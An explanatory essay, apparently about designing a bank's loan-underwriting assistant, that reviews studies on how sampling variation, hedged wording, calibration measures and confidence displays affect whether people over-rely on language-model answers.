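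About 95% of people gave up their own answer when the passages agreed, and about 70% did when one passage disagreed. The fall was almost the same whether the AI's majority answer was right or wrong, so disagreement made people more likely to keep their own answer but no better at judging when they should. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of several other measures similarly found that they reduced overreliance on a language model's advice but didn't improve appropriate reliance. Contradictions inside one explanation also reduced agreement with wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and they at least give people a specific statement to check.

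Two passages seemed to work better than three. Lee and colleagues resampled their data to simulate AIs of different accuracy, and found that people who read three passages had a lower opinion of the AI even when it was nearly always right. That could lead people to ignore a good system. But the result comes from one question with two candidate answers, so it is a weak basis for deciding how many replies to show.

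A few replies also give only a rough picture of the distribution. For our 60/30/10 application, three runs all agree only 24% of the time, and even ten runs could easily include three to nine approvals. An underwriter who saw nine would reasonably think that the assistant is far more consistent than it is.

### When a model is consistently wrong

Running a model more times gives a better estimate of its usual answer, but that answer may still be wrong. For example, Swoopes and colleagues used a logic puzzle that asks which of three women has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, while Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The answer must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers that the researchers print begin by naming Keira. If GPT-4 really named Keira 80% of the time, she would be the majority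 answer in about 90% of sets of three runs and about 99% of sets of 11. A user who trusted the majority would therefore tend to become more confident in the wrong answer as they added runs.

A lower temperature also makes the replies more alike without making them more accurate. A low setting could therefore have produced the ten matching replies from which the participant inferred a reliable database.

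Still, agreement between runs is often some evidence that an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 gave to the four options in multiple-choice questions. For a one-letter answer, the probability of an option is the share of runs at temperature 1 that would choose it, so it measures consistency directly. They then calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was about 0.75 for both models, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true, and the probability it gave to "true" had an AUC of 0.78.

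So about a quarter of such pairs were in the wrong order. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions spread evenly across levels of confidence, which everyday questions are not. All three models are now old, and current models answer many more questions correctly. Their remaining mistakes don't necessarily vary more from run to run, though, because a model that has learned a misconception thoroughly may repeat it every time.

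The bank could measure this for its own assistant by running, say, 1,000 old applications ten times each and grouping them by how many runs agreed. If the answer was right for 85% of the files on which all ten runs agreed, an underwriter who sees ten matching replies could use that figure to estimate how likely they are to be right. The figure would be valid only for similar applications and the same model and settings. Calculating it also requires an independent standard of correctness, which is hard to find in lending because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

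### What the model's probabilities contain and readers miss

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether readers could detect a model's uncertainty from its text. They showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The readers' estimates separated right from wrong answers poorly (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities did so fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

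A good estimate also has to be calibrated, meaning that answers rated 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n(m)/N) × |confidence(m) − accuracy(m)|

The researcher sorts the N answers into bands by confidence. Band m holds n(m) answers, and the formula compares the band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident on 100 files and gets 70 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right. The error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 percentage points. If the assistant gave 65% on every file, the error would be zero, because it got 130 of the 200 right. But its confidence would not help anyone find the mistakes, which is why Steyvers and colleagues report both measures. The readers were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice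 questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in long, short and very brief versions. Their confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A bank that has its assistant write longer explanations could therefore increase people's trust without helping them judge whether its answers are right.

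The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a system that hedges when it should. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Few of them knew the subjects. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An underwriter who doubts an answer can look for a better one by rereading the file or asking the applicant for a document, so a well-placed warning might help her more than it helped these participants.

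### Uncertainty in words

The wording of a hedge may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some answered without AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that were right half the time. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

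| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant. A direct comparison of the two hedged groups found a significant difference only in how willing people were to use the system, so these results don't establish that first-person wording works better. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI.

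Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one. The first-person group was about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges made people warier of the whole system. Such wariness helps when half the answers are wrong, but it would help less with an assistant that is right nine times in ten, because there are far fewer wrong answers to reject.

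The experiment does show that people act on hedges. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedges therefore need to appear in the right places, and the bank can't leave that to the model. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the confidence language models express in their text matches their accuracy poorly. The wording of a sampled reply also depends partly on chance, so the assistant might write "I'm not sure" in one run and "clearly" in the next on the same file. The bank would do better to have its software add the hedge, using a figure the bank has checked against past cases.

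### Percentages on answers, steps and words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested percentages instead of phrases. They divided 192 people into four equal groups and gave them eight hard medical questions with answers from the small model GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a single percentage that the model had given for its whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the argument with a percentage on each step. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

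None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the group that saw no uncertainty. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. By the paper's estimates, agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong. People who saw the step-by-step diagram were less likely to follow links or search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let them judge reliability without looking elsewhere. But their accuracy didn't rise, so the diagram seems to have replaced checking without helping them judge reliability. The paper's text and table give different values for some of these measures, so the size of the change in checking is uncertain.

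The failure may lie partly in the percentages, because no display can help people find mistakes if the scores don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce the scores that current methods supply, which they note are often overconfident, so they deliberately didn't select answers whose scores were good.

Another problem with shading words by their probability is that it measures how likely the model was to choose a word, not how likely the statement is to be true. The Qwen3 model varied between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" for Feynman's birthplace, and both were correct. Shading could mark that phrase as doubtful but leave an invented date unshaded if the model gave it a high probability.

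### What people make of probabilities and sampling

Kim and colleagues note that people, even experts, find numerical uncertainty hard to understand and often misread it. People tend to prefer words, which they find more intuitive, but words are less precise than numbers. One underwriter may take "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another 90%.

A frequency format states a probability as a count, such as "60 of 100 runs". Its main advantage for the bank is that whoever writes it has to say what is being counted. "In 60 of 100 runs on this application, the assistant answered 'approve'" is hard to mistake for the applicant's chance of repaying. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues that used a frequency format to show the uncertainty in a house valuation, drawn as dots that each stood for an equal share of the probability. The dots made people slow down and think more analytically.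 This supports using the format for a numerical estimate, but it doesn't show that people would make better use of a count of the assistant's answers. Miller's warning that people find probabilities unsatisfying as explanations applies to counts too.

To understand even a clear count, readers need to know why one system would give several answers to one question. Swoopes and colleagues suspect that many people don't, because a chatbot that shows one definite reply encourages them to think it has one settled answer. Their experiment didn't test what participants believed beforehand, but the comments they collected fit this hypothesis. The participant who worked on the puzzle and was "just surprised" by the disagreement was a university student in a sample where most people had some technical background. Some of Lee's participants thought that the AI had got confused, and others thought that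 somebody had programmed it with a database.

Neither belief includes a random draw. A person who thinks the system looks answers up will take differing answers as a sign of a fault in its records, and one who thinks it got confused may expect its answers to become consistent if asked again. The bank could add a sentence: "This assistant picks its answer partly at random, so it can give different answers when run again on the same file." The bank should test this sentence on applicants before relying on it, since some may conclude that the decision was made entirely at random.

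### The cost of reading the spread

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median length of 115 words. At the 238 words a minute that Suzuki and Wang assume, an underwriter would read one in about half a minute and ten in nearly five minutes. Reading ten instead of one for each of 100,000 applications a year would take more than 7,000 extra hours. She would probably start skimming. Swoopes and colleagues suggest skimming as one reason their participants didn't report a significantly heavier workload with ten answers than with one.

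An underwriter who read the full text of ten runs would spend much of the time on changes in wording. When Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies to the same or closely related questions, the most common difference was that one reply paraphrased the other. The underwriter needs to know whether the runs reached different decisions or cited different facts, and those differences are hard to find among the paraphrases.

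A tally avoids most of the extra reading, since "Of 100 runs, 60 approved, 30 referred and 10 declined" takes only a few seconds to read. The bank could add the most common reason for each outcome. It also wouldn't have to choose which reply to print first, a choice that matters because Lee's participants scored lower on the main question when the wrong passage came first. But a tally doesn't let readers cross-check details, which some of Swoopes's participants valued. If seven runs mention a missed payment and three describe a clean record, at least one group is wrong about the file. Software could flag that conflict so that the underwriter checks only that line.

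People may also like a system less when it is honest about its variation or uncertainty. Disagreement between outputs lowered people's opinion of the AI in Lee's experiment, and first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system in Kim's. A company that judges its product by customer satisfaction would therefore have a reason to hide the variation. But if the assistant does give different answers about the same file, a lower opinion of it may be more accurate.

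All of these experiments put people in something like the underwriter's position, judging answers to questions that didn't affect them. An applicant who learns that she would have been declined in only ten of 100 runs is directly affected. She may be angry, and she may ask for another run. A researcher who measured only trust or satisfaction would count that reaction against the display, even though the applicant had understood the decision correctly.
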